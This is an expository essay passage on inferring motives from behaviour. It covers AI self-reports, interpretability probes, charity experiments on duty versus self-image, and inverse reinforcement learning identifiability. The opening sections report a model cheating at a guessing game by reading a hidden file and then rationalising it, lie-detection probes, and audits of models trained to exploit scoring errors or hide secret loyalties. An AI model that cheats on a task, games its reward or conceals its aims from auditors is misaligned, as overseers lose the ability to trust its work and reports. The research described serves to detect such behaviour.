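Aditya and Gerson also asked models to judge their own conduct. They gave Kimi K2 Thinking 15 guesses to find a secret number between 1 and 1,024. After each wrong guess, a program indicated whether the number was higher or lower, but gave the wrong direction 30% of the time. The program's code also revealed which file contained the number. The model cheated by reading the file in 76.8% of its attempts.

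After the model had cheated, Aditya and Gerson asked it whether reading the file was a legitimate solution. It said yes about 80% of the time when they phrased the question in the first person, but never when they phrased it in the third person. They interpret the difference as a degree of rationalisation. The model's earlier reasoning supports this interpretation, because it often contained the phrase "But maybe we can cheat".

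A person who made excuses like this would probably be protecting their self-image. The model's excuses may have a simpler explanation. It learned to write text that fits what came before, and a defence of its conduct fits a record in which it has just cheated. Either way, the reasoning it wrote beforehand is better evidence of why it cheated than the answer it gave afterwards, much as Ericsson and Simon would expect of people.

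Self-reports did better in another of Aditya and Gerson's tests. They asked a newer model, Kimi K2.5, to improve an email to investors, and it discovered that the company's main client was using the company's product to track an ethnic minority. The model often added a warning to the email. When it had to justify its edits, it cited protecting investors in every case, legal compliance in 97% and ethical concerns in only 84%. Yet removing the ethical problem cut the rate of warnings from 65% to 35%, about three times the effect of any other single change to the prompt. When Aditya and Gerson asked the model to rank its motives instead, it most often put human rights first, whether they asked in the first person or the third.

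The model may have listed every reason it could think of when it had to justify itself, and a ranking made it choose between them. But investigators can't assume that rankings will always work better. They could trust this one only because they had also tested the model's behaviour.

### Looking inside

Investigators can find evidence of the inner workings of people and models without relying on what they report. In 2007 William Harbaugh, Ulrich Mayr and Daniel Burghart scanned the brains of 19 women while a computer transferred some of their money to a food bank. Even compulsory transfers increased activity in brain areas that respond to rewards. The women who responded more strongly to the food bank's gains also gave more when they could choose. This is evidence that they cared about the food bank's income, because a compulsory payment gives the payer little reason to feel generous.

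Researchers can measure a language model's internal activity much more completely. A *linear probe* multiplies each of the model's internal activations by a weight and adds the results to give a score. Researchers choose the weights so that the score is high for one kind of text, such as lies, and low for another. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained such probes in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They set the score threshold so that only 1% of ordinary conversations would be wrongly flagged, and the best probe then caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers.

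Later in 2025, Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues tested lie detectors, including probes, on a wider range of lies in *Liars' Bench*. The detectors consistently missed some kinds of lies, especially those a reader could not have identified from the conversation alone. Examining a model's inner workings would be most useful in those cases. Even a perfect lie detector would not reveal why a model lied, for example whether it was protecting itself or sparing someone's feelings.

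Samuel Marks and colleagues looked for a motive more directly in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They taught a model about invented errors in the automatic system that scores models during training, for instance that it gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. They then rewarded the model for exploiting some of these errors. The model went on to exploit others as well, so it seemed to have acquired a general aim of doing whatever it thought would score well.

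Four teams who did not know about this aim then investigated the model. The three that could examine its internal activity and training data found the aim, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. This result supports the process view, but the training data contained documents about the scoring errors, and there might be no such documents for a model whose aims arose by accident.

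*AuditBench* (2026), by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, made it harder for an investigator to solve the task just by finding a revealing document. Its 56 models have 14 kinds of hidden behaviour between them, such as secret loyalty to a country, and do not admit to the behaviour when asked. An AI investigator did best with tools for questioning the models from outside in many different ways. Tools for examining the models' internal activity sometimes helped, but less. Some tools produced good evidence on their own but didn't help the investigator, which often failed to use that evidence.

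### Do inner workings need interpreting too?

A sceptic can object that a brain scan or a probe's score is no easier to interpret than a fair price. For example, Broca's area is a part of the brain known for its role in language, but it is also active in many other tasks. Russell Poldrack calculated in 2006 that if the probability that someone is using language starts at 0.50, finding activity there raises it only to 0.69. Similarly, activity in a reward area may mean that a donor gave for the pleasure of it, or just that she was pleased with the result.

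Dietrich and List accept part of this objection. They reject attempts to replace explanations based on beliefs and preferences with explanations based on brain processes, even though the mind depends on the brain. On their view, a mental state is defined at least partly by its role, and the role of a preference is to motivate what the agent does, so a pattern of brain activity is not a preference just because a researcher calls it one.

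Researchers can test whether a pattern plays this role by changing it and seeing what happens. In 2024 Anthropic, an AI company, strengthened a pattern inside its model Claude that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Claude then brought up the bridge in its answers to almost any question, and sometimes said that it was the bridge. The pattern strongly affected Claude's behaviour, but hardly anyone would say that Claude's motive was to promote the bridge. A motive should also lead an agent to choose different acts in different situations because they serve the same end.

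By that standard, the best evidence that Marks's model had a hidden aim was how it behaved when it encountered errors it had never been rewarded for exploiting. The internal evidence may still have been useful, even if a behaviourist might call it unnecessary, because someone first has to think of testing for that aim, and the team that could only talk to the model did not think of it.

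## Does a sense of duty show when the choice will probably have no effect?

A person who acts from duty may care about deciding rightly even when the decision has no effect. Kant argued in 1797 that you must not lie even to a murderer who asks whether your friend is hiding in your house, whatever the consequences of telling the truth. Chen and Schonger (2022), in *Social preferences or sacred values?*, tested for this sense of duty with an experiment on giving to charity.

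Each participant writes down a donation and seals it in an envelope. With a known probability p, the experimenters open the envelope and carry out the decision. Otherwise they shred it unread, and the charity gets a *default* amount fixed in advance. If people write down a different amount when p is low, they probably care about something besides the results.

### Three kinds of preference

Chen and Schonger distinguish the outcome, meaning what everyone ends up with, from the decision that the participant writes down. They then define three kinds of preference:

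- **Consequentialist:** only the outcome matters. This covers selfish people, altruists, envious people and those who want the recipient to think well of them.
- **Deontological** (from the Greek for duty): the person ranks decisions by how well they fulfil a duty, and looks at outcomes only to choose between decisions that fulfil it equally well.
- **Mixed:** both matter, and the person will give up some of one for more of the other.

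A deontological preference ranks options by duty first and compares their outcomes only when they tie on duty, just as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when the first letters match. Outcomes have to matter at some point because a duty often permits more than one option. For example, someone who believes they must give at least a tenth of their money still has to decide whether to give more.

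### Why the odds shouldn't matter to a consequentialist

Chen and Schonger prove that a consequentialist who respects first-order stochastic dominance will give the same amount at every p above zero (the *invariance theorem*). One lottery *dominates* another if, for every outcome, its chance of producing that outcome or a worse one is no higher. For someone who prefers more money, an even chance of £10 or nothing dominates an even chance of £5 or nothing. For an altruist, "worse" might mean that the recipient gets less. Someone who respects dominance never prefers a dominated lottery to the one that dominates it, and always prefers the dominating lottery if its chance is strictly lower for at least one outcome.

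The proof is in *Supplementary Materials for Social preferences or sacred values?* (2022). Suppose a consequentialist gives 1 unit rather than 4 when p is 0.5.

1. If the experimenters shred the envelope, both decisions lead to the same default. They differ only in what happens if the experimenters open it.
2. This person must like the result of giving 1 at least as much as the result of giving 4. Otherwise, writing down 4 would lead to a better result half the time and the same result the other half, so it would dominate writing down 1.
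3. Now let p fall to 0.1. Writing down 1 leads to a result that is at least as good one time in ten, and to the same default the rest of the time. It therefore dominates writing down 4, and the person has no reason to switch.

The same reasoning works for any two amounts and any two probabilities above zero. It is easier to see for someone who maximises expected utility, because both the cost of giving another penny and the good it does shrink in proportion to p. But people often violate expected utility theory, so a test that relied on it could fail for reasons unrelated to duty. Dominance is a much weaker assumption, and several of the theories economists use to explain these violations also satisfy it.

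### An example with 10 units

Dan and Eva each have 10 units of money and keep all of it if the experimenters shred the envelope. Dan maximises his own money plus 2 times the square root of what the recipient gets. Eva gets the same bonus from the amount she writes down, whether or not the recipient ever gets it. If d is the gift, they maximise:

Dan: p × (10 − d + 2√d) + (1 − p) × 10

Eva: p × (10 − d) + (1 − p) × 10 + 2√d

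If Dan gives d units, giving slightly more costs him p per unit and brings a benefit of p ÷ √d. These are equal when d is 1, so his best gift is 1 unit whatever p is. Eva's cost is also p, but her benefit is 1 ÷ √d, so her best gift is 1/p², which is 1 unit when the decision is certain to count (p = 1) and 4 units when it has an even chance (p = 1/2).

| | Value of giving 1 | Value of giving 4 | Best gift |
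|---|---|---|---|
| **Dan, p = 1** | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| **Eva, p = 1** | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| **Dan, p = 0.5** | 10.5 | 10 | 1 |
| **Eva, p = 0.5** | 11.5 | 12 | 4 |

When every decision counts, the recipient always gets what Eva writes down, so her function is the same as Dan's, and we couldn't tell them apart with any number of ordinary dictator games. But when p is below about 0.32, Eva gives away everything, while Dan still gives 1.

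### What people wrote down

Chen and Schonger ran the experiment in Zurich with participants aged 18 to 30. Most had 20 Swiss francs to divide between themselves and Doctors Without Borders. Participants watched a demonstration of the shredder and of the wheel that would decide which envelopes to open. The experimenters also opened the shredder's bin to show that it really destroyed paper. p was 15/16 for some participants and 3/16 for others.

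Of the 264 participants, 193 had their envelopes shredded, so their decisions are unknown. The remaining 71 gave an average of 25% of their money when p was high and 38% when it was low. The difference is large, but with so few envelopes it is significant only at the 10% level. A comparison of medians was significant at the 5% level.

The second experiment was online, with 902 people who could share a 50-cent bonus with the Red Cross. The average gift rose from 18% of the bonus when the decision was certain to count to 27% when p was 0.01, a trend significant at the 5% level. In this version, the researchers saw every decision. Chen and Schonger suggest that this would make gifts vary less with p if people cared about the researchers or the study. It could also make gifts vary more, because a participant who wants to impress a researcher by giving expects to give up less money when p is low.

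The online rise in giving is small considering how much cheaper giving became. At p = 0.01, someone who chose to give the full 50 cents would lose half a cent on average. Eva would have given everything. Either few people care about the decision itself, or a modest gift satisfies most of those who do.

Chen and Schonger also fitted the online data with a model in which everyone likes money but dislikes departing from an ideal gift. They estimated the ideal at 25% of the money, assuming that it is the same for everyone. But the average ideal would also be 25% if half the participants felt that they should give half and the others felt no duty to give anything.

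Bone marrow donation may be a similar case outside the laboratory. Theodore Bergstrom and colleagues found in 2009 that people were more likely to join the register if they belonged to an ethnic group whose members were less likely to be asked to donate. But volunteers can change their minds when asked to donate, and ethnic groups differ in other ways, so this is much weaker evidence than a randomized experiment would provide.

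### Fairness, effort and carelessness

Some people break the dominance condition for respectable reasons. A parent with one sweet and two children may prefer tossing a coin to simply giving it to either child, even if both results are equally good, because the parent cares about each child's chance. In the envelope experiment, someone with similar concerns might care about how much the charity can *expect* to get.

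Suppose Fay wants the recipient to expect 5 of her 10 units. She gives 5 when p is 1. If p falls to 0.5 and the default gives the recipient nothing, she has to write down 10. If the default gives the recipient everything, it already provides an expected 5, so she writes down 0. Lowering p should therefore raise gifts when the default gives nothing and reduce them when it gives everything.

Chen and Schonger used both defaults in Zurich, and gifts rose under each, from 28% to 40% when the default was nothing and from 20% to 34% when it was everything. The online results moved in the same direction under both defaults. The groups are small, but Fay's kind of fairness can't easily explain a rise under both.

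Another possibility is that people think less carefully when their decision will probably not count, and fall back on a rule of thumb such as giving half. If so, they should decide faster when p is low, but participants in Zurich took about as long at low p as at high p. The online data are less useful because the researchers recorded only the length of the whole session, which included typing three paragraphs.

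Carelessness could raise the average even without a rule of thumb. Someone who picks an amount at random gives half on average, which is more than most people give. If 28% of the online participants picked at random at p = 0.01 and the rest gave 18%, the average would be the observed 27%. In Zurich, about half of the low-p group would have had to choose at random to produce the observed average. That seems too many, because these participants had watched a shredder demonstration and then solved at least one puzzle to qualify.

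### The fully dutiful person stays hidden

A man who believes he must give a tenth of his money, and would otherwise keep it all, writes down 1 unit at every p, exactly as Dan does. Chen and Schonger acknowledge that the odds affect neither pure consequentialists nor people with purely deontological preferences. The experiment can reveal a sense of duty only in people who weigh it against something else.

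If nobody's gift had changed, the participants could all have been egoists, or all have been people who do their duty regardless of the cost. Gifts could also have fallen as p fell, if people thought duty required less than they wanted to give out of concern for the charity. So the theorem alone doesn't predict that gifts rise as p falls.

Eva's motive is also probably not what Kant would have called duty. She writes down 4 units when she may not have to pay and 1 when she is sure to. She lets the expected cost affect how far she does what she thinks is right, like a merchant who is honest only as long as it isn't too expensive.

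The economists define a "deontological" motive as any motive that attaches to the decision itself. This includes believing that one ought to give, but also enjoying ticking a generous box, which is an inclination. The rise in Zurich is therefore evidence that some people care about more than results, but not that they were acting on a principle.

### A good opinion of oneself at a discount

Shredding hides the decision from everyone except the person who made it. If Eva's bonus came from thinking of herself as generous, her formula would be the same, and she would still give more as p fell. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that a decision makes no difference once the experimenters shred it. That assumption fails if participants feel generous because of a decision that was never carried out.

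Chen and Schonger reply that self-image and duty are different ideas. Economists usually model self-image as an investment with long-term consequences, and in these models people's decisions change when they expect to find out about their peers. Kantian duty involves neither. The distinction is sound, but it doesn't show whether duty or self-image motivated the participants, because they could still benefit from a better self-image after the envelope was shredded.

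In *Eliciting Moral Preferences under Image Concerns*, Bénabou, Falk and colleagues (2024) show how someone who cares only about consequences, including their image, can appear to follow an absolute rule. In their model, people know how much they care about a cause when they act, but later forget and have to judge themselves by what they did. Suppose an experimenter lists bribes from €0 to €200, asks a woman which she would accept, and draws one at random to offer her. If she refuses them all, she seems to have turned down €200, but on average she has given up only €100.

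Bénabou and colleagues tested the model with about 700 people, who could take money or have €350 donated to treat tuberculosis patients, enough on average to save one life. Some made a single choice between the donation and €100, while others chose between the donation and each of a list of amounts. When other people would see and judge the decisions, 63% of those with the single choice gave up the €100, compared with 72% of those with the list. When nobody could link the decisions to them, 59% of those with the single choice gave it up, compared with 48% of those with the list. This reversal falls just short of statistical significance at the 5% level.

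This only partly supports the self-image explanation of the Zurich result. It supports the idea that uncertainty makes a good image cheaper, but the list led to less generosity in the private condition, where only self-image could be at work. In the model, this happens because someone facing the list must also refuse larger bribes to look as good as a truly generous person, and people who care only slightly about their image don't bother. People choosing with a sealed envelope don't have to refuse larger bribes, so the private result may not apply to Zurich.

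Zachary Grossman had already varied the probability that a gift would take effect, in *Self-Signaling Versus Social-Signaling in Giving*. People who give to think well of themselves should give more when that probability falls. Grossman found little evidence of this and stronger evidence that people cared what others would think. But Eva's sense of duty predicts the same increase, so the lack of clear evidence for it counts against both duty and self-image as motives.

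### When uncertainty makes people less generous

Höchtl, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2024), in *How Noise Shapes Social Choice*, found the opposite of the Zurich result. Half of their 828 participants each divided 10 points with another person. In some groups the decision always counted, while in others there was a 50% chance that a default would replace it. A separate set of choices identified the people who were willing to give up money for or because of someone else. Among these people, the average gift was:

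| | Average gift out of 10 |
|---|---|
| The decision always counted | 3.29 |
| 50% chance that the recipient would get nothing instead | 1.68 |
| 50% chance that the recipient would get everything instead | 1.94 |

Dan would not have changed his gift, and Eva would have increased hers. Fay would have given less with the generous default but more with the selfish one. Höchtl and colleagues suggest that people interpret the default in whatever way suits them. If it is generous, they can tell themselves that the recipient will probably do well anyway, and if it is selfish, that perhaps keeping the money is normal. They also point out that their result contradicts the idea that people get a warm glow from the proposal itself, at least if the glow doesn't depend on whether the proposal takes effect.

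Höchtl and colleagues also ran a small version in which the decision had only a 20% chance of counting, close to the 3/16 in Zurich. The people willing to give up money gave 2.23 on average, still less than when the decision was certain to count, which suggests that the 50% chance wasn't simply too high to bring out a sense of duty. The recipient was another participant rather than a medical charity, and perhaps people feel less duty to a fellow student who is no worse off than they are.

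Regner and Matthey (2021), in *Actions and the Self*, found both reactions in the same experiment. One person could send up to €10 to another, the experimenters tripled it, and the second person decided how much to return. The 128 students chose an amount to return if the money was certain to arrive, and if it had a 90% or 80% chance of arriving. Half of them also chose an amount for a 50% chance. If the returned money didn't arrive, the second person kept it.

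| As the money became less likely to arrive | Students |
|---|---|
| Returned less | 41 |
| Returned the same | 55 |
| Returned more | 21 |
| Never returned anything | 11 |

Regner and Matthey explain that concern for self-image could make people either more generous or more selfish. Uncertainty makes it easier to feel generous, but it also gives people an excuse to be selfish, because the money might not have arrived anyway. Since it can account for both, the self-image explanation is hard to refute, much as egoism is when the egoist adds a new selfish motive after each counterexample. We can make a definite prediction about how someone with Eva's sense of duty would behave, and only 21 students behaved that way.

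Returning the same amount each time didn't necessarily make a student principled. When Regner and Matthey unexpectedly let everyone choose which of the cases would apply, 22 of the 55 students who had done this chose one in which the money might not arrive. The risk would make sense for a student who felt a duty to write down a fair amount but didn't otherwise care whether it arrived, but not for one who cared only about results and preferred returning €15 to keeping it. Economists would define the first student's preference as purely deontological, although Kant would probably have called it an evasion. Some of the 22 may have chosen carelessly.

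Other evidence supports the Zurich result. *Ex-ante Commitments to "Give if you Win" Exceed Donations After a Win?* (2018) reports five experiments with 1,363 people who could give away part of a small lottery prize. They were 23% more likely to promise a donation before the draw than to give one after winning, and they promised 25% more. Signalling explains this too, as does loss aversion, the dislike of losing what one already has. As Bénabou and colleagues note, a 2016 overview by Gary Charness and colleagues found no clear pattern in how random payment affects behaviour.

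The disagreement matters for other research on generosity, because experimenters often ask for many decisions and carry out only one. Most of Andreoni and Miller's students made eight decisions, so each decision had a one in eight chance of counting. If Chen and Schonger are right, such experiments make people look more generous than they would be if every decision counted. If the pattern Höchtl and colleagues found is more typical, the experiments make people look less generous.

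### What would settle it

None of these other experiments shredded the decisions, so none of them is a true replication. Judging by the spread of gifts in Zurich, a new study would need roughly 90 opened envelopes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 13 percentage points. At a p of 3/16, the low group alone would need about 480 participants. The study should also include a group whose decisions are certain to count, because Höchtl and colleagues found a fall when comparing against such a group.

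A larger sample would show whether gifts rise, but not why. Regner and Matthey propose a variation in which the giver always pays, even if the money never reaches the other person. They designed it to isolate the use of uncertainty as an excuse, but it could also reveal the fully dutiful person whom the envelopes can't detect. Dan's best gift would then be p², because he would pay the full cost for a smaller chance of doing good.

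| Gift when p falls from 1 to 0.5 | The giver pays only if the decision counts | The giver always pays |
|---|---|---|
| **Dan,** who cares about results | stays at 1 | falls from 1 to 0.25 |
| **Eva,** who also cares about the decision | rises from 1 to 4 | stays at 1 |
| **A man with a fixed duty to give a tenth** | stays at 1 | stays at 1 |

If someone gave the same amount in both versions, that would be good evidence of a motive that depends on neither the cost nor the results. Habit could produce the same pattern, so the experimenters would need to use an unfamiliar decision.

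Eva's row would still be the same whether her bonus came from duty or self-image. To tell the two apart, experimenters could use a duty to give a specific amount. Suppose participants have promised a charity 3 of their 10 units before they learn about the envelopes. As p falls, a sense of duty should raise low gifts towards 3 but no further, because a promise of 3 doesn't require 6. Someone who wants to feel generous should go on to give 6 or more, since giving more costs very little when p is low.

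If gifts clustered at 3, a sceptic could still argue that the participants wanted to see themselves as people who keep their promises. Experimenters could test this by telling some of them that they will get a written reminder of their decision a month later. If people give more at low p when they expect the reminder, self-image is probably part of the reason. If the reminder makes no difference, the self-image motive modelled by Bénabou and colleagues becomes less likely, because it depends on what people will later remember. Self-approval that lasts only until the envelope is sealed would be much harder to rule out.

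## How much must inverse reinforcement learning assume about the chooser?

Chen and Schonger had to assume that people never choose a dominated lottery to infer a motive from their sealed envelopes. Researchers in *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), a branch of machine learning, have to write such assumptions into a program, which makes it easier to see how much of the answer comes from the assumptions and how much from the choices.

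IRL describes a chooser's world in five parts:

- **State:** a situation the agent can be in, such as standing at the counter with a customer.
- **Action:** something the agent can do in a state, such as charging the fair price. Each action leads to a new state with some probability.
- **Reward function (R):** a score for each action in each state, which may also depend on the state that follows.
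- **Discount factor (γ):** a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies a reward for each step it has to wait.
- **Policy (π):** what the agent does in every state, or how likely it is to take each action there.

Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for the policy that earns the most discounted reward under a given reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, tries to infer the reward function from a given policy. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes what may be its largest application. Researchers used 110 million trips from Google Maps to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, without needing to know the reasons for those preferences. This improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%.

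A policy covers more than a record of past sales because it includes what the merchant would do in states that haven't come up yet. Much of the theory assumes that the observer knows the whole policy, so the remaining ambiguities are problems of identification.

### An agent that wants nothing

If every action earns the merchant a reward of zero, whatever he does is optimal. A reward of zero therefore fits any behaviour, as Ng and Russell recognised from the start. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that no series of experiments can rule out a zero reward, because an agent that doesn't care what happens may behave exactly like one that does. They are less worried about rewards that differ only in scale or by a constant, since doubling every reward or adding 5 to all of them changes no decision in any environment.

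Many IRL programs exclude the zero reward with the assumption that agents choose better actions more often. A common version, *Boltzmann rationality*, makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(β × Q). Q is the expected discounted reward from taking the action and acting optimally afterward, and β measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. An agent with no preferences would then charge the fair price half the time, so a thousand fair sales in a row would be practically impossible.

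The sales alone don't justify this conclusion, because a merchant who charges the labeled price out of habit, and doesn't care what he earns, would also make a thousand fair sales. The assumption of Boltzmann rationality excludes him before anyone looks at the data.

### Moving tomorrow's reward to today

In 1999 Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell described a less obvious ambiguity, *reward shaping*. Give each state s any number Φ(s), and add this amount to the reward for each step from a state s to the next state s′:

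γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

When the agent leaves a state, it loses whatever it gained from this on entering. Over the whole future, the additions sum to −Φ of the starting state regardless of what the agent does, so they can't affect which policy is best.

Suppose the merchant earns 2 from a fair sale today or 5 from overcharging. Tomorrow he will earn 10 if he has a good name and 5 if he has a bad one, and then he retires. His discount factor is 0.9. Let Φ be 10 for a good name, 5 for a bad name, and 0 for today and for retirement.

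| | Original reward today, then tomorrow | Total | Shaped reward today, then tomorrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fair price** | 2, then 10 | 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11 | 11, then 0 | 11 |
| **Overcharging** | 5, then 5 | 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.5 | 9.5, then 0 | 9.5 |

The fair price is better by 1.5 under both reward functions, so a Boltzmann-rational merchant with a β of 1 would charge it 82% of the time under either. But the functions describe different motives. Under the first, the merchant is prudent and charges fairly for the sake of tomorrow's profit. Under the second, which shaping produces from the first, he values the fair sale itself and places no value on tomorrow, which looks like honesty.

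Rawat and Rust mention an even simpler reward function that always fits, in which each action's reward is the logarithm of its probability. The merchant would get −0.20 for the fair price and −1.70 for overcharging, and nothing tomorrow. On this account, he likes an action more the more often he chooses it.

### Second environments and fixed points

Changing the environment can distinguish the original reward function from the shaped one. Suppose the customer is a stranger passing through, and the merchant will keep his good name whatever he charges. Under the original function, overcharging is now worth 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14, compared with 11 for the fair price, so he would charge fairly only about 5% of the time. Under the shaped function, the fair price is still worth 11 and overcharging is worth 9.5, so he would charge fairly 82% of the time.

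This test works only if the shaped function rewards the act of charging fairly. If it rewards the step to a good name instead, the merchant also receives that reward after overcharging the stranger, and the two functions again predict the same choice. The test therefore distinguishes a merchant who values the act from one who values what it leads to, as Chen and Schonger tried to do with their envelopes.

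Haoyang Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that two environments can be enough to identify a reward function up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different effects in each. Amin and Singh show that an experimenter who can design any environment needs only a few, at least if the agent always acts optimally. Real experimenters have less freedom, but they can often change what an action leads to or who benefits from it, for instance by pairing the same person with different partners.

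Inferring rewards also requires looking at states the agent rarely reaches. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that behaviour in one environment cannot rule out shaping or any change to the rewards for events that never happen under the agent's policy. For example, if no stranger ever comes to a merchant's shop, his sales are no evidence of how he values cheating one.

Researchers who can't change the environment can fix some rewards in advance. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes two ways of doing this, one from econometrics and one from machine learning. Suppose the merchant can also close his shop permanently, and we assume that closing is worth 0 to him in every state. The shaped function is then wrong, because it would give him a reward of −10 for closing with a good name. Rawat and Rust report that a 2026 study of people reading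 serialised fiction used the same idea, setting the reward for giving up on the story to zero.

Rawat and Rust warn that such assumptions are far from harmless. If the merchant would be ashamed to close, the estimated rewards could fit his choices perfectly and still be wrong about what he wants.

Observers can also fix the reward and infer the agent's beliefs. In a 2025 study of professional tennis players, economists assumed that a server cares only about winning the game to estimate how players thought their choice of serve affected their chances. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) suggests that an observer who knows neither the agent's wants nor its beliefs can pursue a more modest aim, working out which actions are still possible in a new situation instead of looking for the correct model of the agent. For example, if the merchant might think the stranger is an inspector,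 both prices may be possible.

Some predictions don't require knowing the correct reward function. If the town fined the merchant 2 for overcharging, the total for overcharging would fall from 9.5 to 7.5 under both the original and the shaped function. The town council could therefore predict how he would respond without knowing whether he was prudent or honest.

### Wants and mistakes

These methods assume the observer knows how an agent gets from its wants to its choices. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider what happens without that knowledge. They represent the process that turns wants into choices as a *planner*, a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner includes all the agent's skill, bias and confusion.

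They prove that any reward function fits any policy if we choose a suitable planner. The proof is very short, because one possible planner returns the observed policy whatever the reward function is. For a merchant who usually makes profitable choices, the possible explanations include:

| Explanation | What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|
| **Sensible** | Profit | Usually picks what serves his aim |
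| **Perverse** | To lose money | Usually picks what defeats his aim |
| **Habitual** | Nothing | Follows fixed habits |
| **Self-satisfied** | To do whatever he in fact does | Picks whatever is most rewarding at the moment |

These explanations predict the same choices in every possible state, including when a stranger passes through, so no further experiment on the merchant's choices can separate them. But they have different implications for how to help him. Giving him what he wants would mean making him rich if he is sensible and ruining him if he is perverse. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that a helper who can't rule out any reward function can't rule out doing at least half as badly as the worst possible helper.

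### Does the simplest explanation win?

Scientists often have many theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that describes something. They argue that this wouldn't pick out the sensible explanation:

1. Running a planner on its reward function produces the policy. So no explanation that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.
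2. The habitual explanation consists of the policy and a reward of zero, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be.
3. The perverse explanation is the sensible one with two minus signs added, so these two are about equally simple.
4. The sensible explanation must also say how far the merchant falls short of his aims in each state. The policy doesn't contain this information, so the sensible explanation is probably more complex than the habitual one.

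Their proofs about the habitual and perverse explanations apply to programming languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. They only conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex, and in support they cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. To say what these people really wanted, we would have to decide how much of each price was a mistake, and people disagree about what is rational, even within the same culture.

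One reply is that the conjecture may be false. If people have something like a reward function and a planner in their heads, the shortest description of their behaviour may include both. The sensible explanation would then be about as simple as the habitual one. But the perverse explanation would be just as simple, so an observer still couldn't use simplicity to choose among the three.

Another reply is to measure simplicity differently. Armstrong and Mindermann consider counting a program's running time as well as its length, but the habitual explanation does well on that measure too. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude it, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect other strange explanations to survive, such as one that attributes some of the merchant's choices to habit and the rest to a wish to do whatever he does.

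Someone helping the merchant has to act on the reward function alone, so a strange division of the merchant's behavior could mislead them even if it predicted every choice correctly. The argument doesn't raise the same problem for physics. Physicists explain events by laws and starting conditions, and they could divide these strangely and still make all the same predictions.

People often agree about what someone else wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which they can't have learned from observation alone. Assuming that people are usually better than chance at getting what they want would rule out the perverse merchant. It wouldn't distinguish a prudent merchant from an honest one, because both are good at getting what they want.

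Armstrong and Mindermann give another example that is closer to this problem. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob is playing very confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want money and expect to win because her cards are strong, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and expect to lose because he seems confident. She would call in either case, even though the two goals are opposite.

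The steps Alice took in deciding could reveal which it was, as defenders of the process view would expect. But an investigator would have to know that the part of her mind that seems to represent the cards really does. We could also watch what she does when she knows Bob's hand, though we would still be relying on normative assumptions.

### When the assumption is slightly wrong

Any program that infers rewards assumes some model of behaviour, and no simple model describes people exactly. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse how errors in this model affect the inferred reward function. They study three common models: perfect rationality, Boltzmann rationality, and one in which the agent prefers varied choices as well as high reward.

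Some errors about the chooser are harmless. If an observer assumes Boltzmann rationality but gets β wrong, the inferred rewards are too large or too small but still rank policies correctly. An observer who only wants the best policy can find it by watching any agent that takes every action sometimes and the best one most often. Skalse and Abate find no harmless errors for an observer who assumes perfect rationality.

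Under all three models, even a tiny error in the discount factor or in what actions lead to makes it impossible to guarantee that the inferred reward function is within 0.5 of the true one, on a scale where the largest possible distance between two reward functions is 1.

Reward shaping helps to explain why, because the amounts it adds cancel only at the right discount factor. If they cancel at 0.9 and we use 0.91, each step leaves an error of 0.01 × Φ(s′). Φ can be as large as we like. If Φ(s′) is 1,000, the error is 10, as much as the merchant earns on his best day.

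A larger error about the merchant's patience can lead an observer to mistake prudence for principle. Suppose the merchant cares only about profit and has a discount factor of 0.9, but the observer thinks it is 0.5. The observer calculates that the fair price is worth 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 and overcharging is worth 5 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5, so he expects a merchant who wants only profit to overcharge. When the merchant charges the fair price instead, the observer concludes that honesty itself must be worth at least 0.5 to him.

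Skalse and Abate's results describe the worst case, so typical errors may be much smaller. Their proof that small errors in the observed policy can also be disastrous relies on reward functions very close to zero, which they consider unlikely. They cite 2021 experiments by Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan, in which wrong behavioural models led to large errors but better models reduced them. Some researchers have built models that include known biases, such as overweighting the near future. Others have tried to learn the planner from data, but have met significant practical difficulties.

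### A prohibition or a very large penalty

Suppose an official refuses every bribe up to 100. He may follow a rule against taking any bribe. Or taking a bribe may feel as bad to him as losing some amount c, so he accepts only offers greater than c. If he is perfectly rational, the rule and any value of c above 100 fit his refusals equally well.

If he sometimes makes mistakes, his refusals contain a little more information. Boltzmann rationality with β = 0.1 models these mistakes by setting the chance that he accepts to 1 ÷ (1 + exp((c − b) ÷ 10)).

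| | Chance of refusing one offer of 100 | Chance of refusing ten |
|---|---|---|
| **Penalty of 110** | 73% | 4% |
| **Penalty of 150** | 99% | 94% |
| **Penalty of 1,000** | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| **Prohibition** | 100% | 100% |

Ten refusals make a penalty of 110 unlikely but are hardly any evidence against a penalty of 150. Raising the penalty always improves the fit, so a program searching for the best-fitting penalty would keep raising it forever unless its designers had built in a preference for smaller ones.

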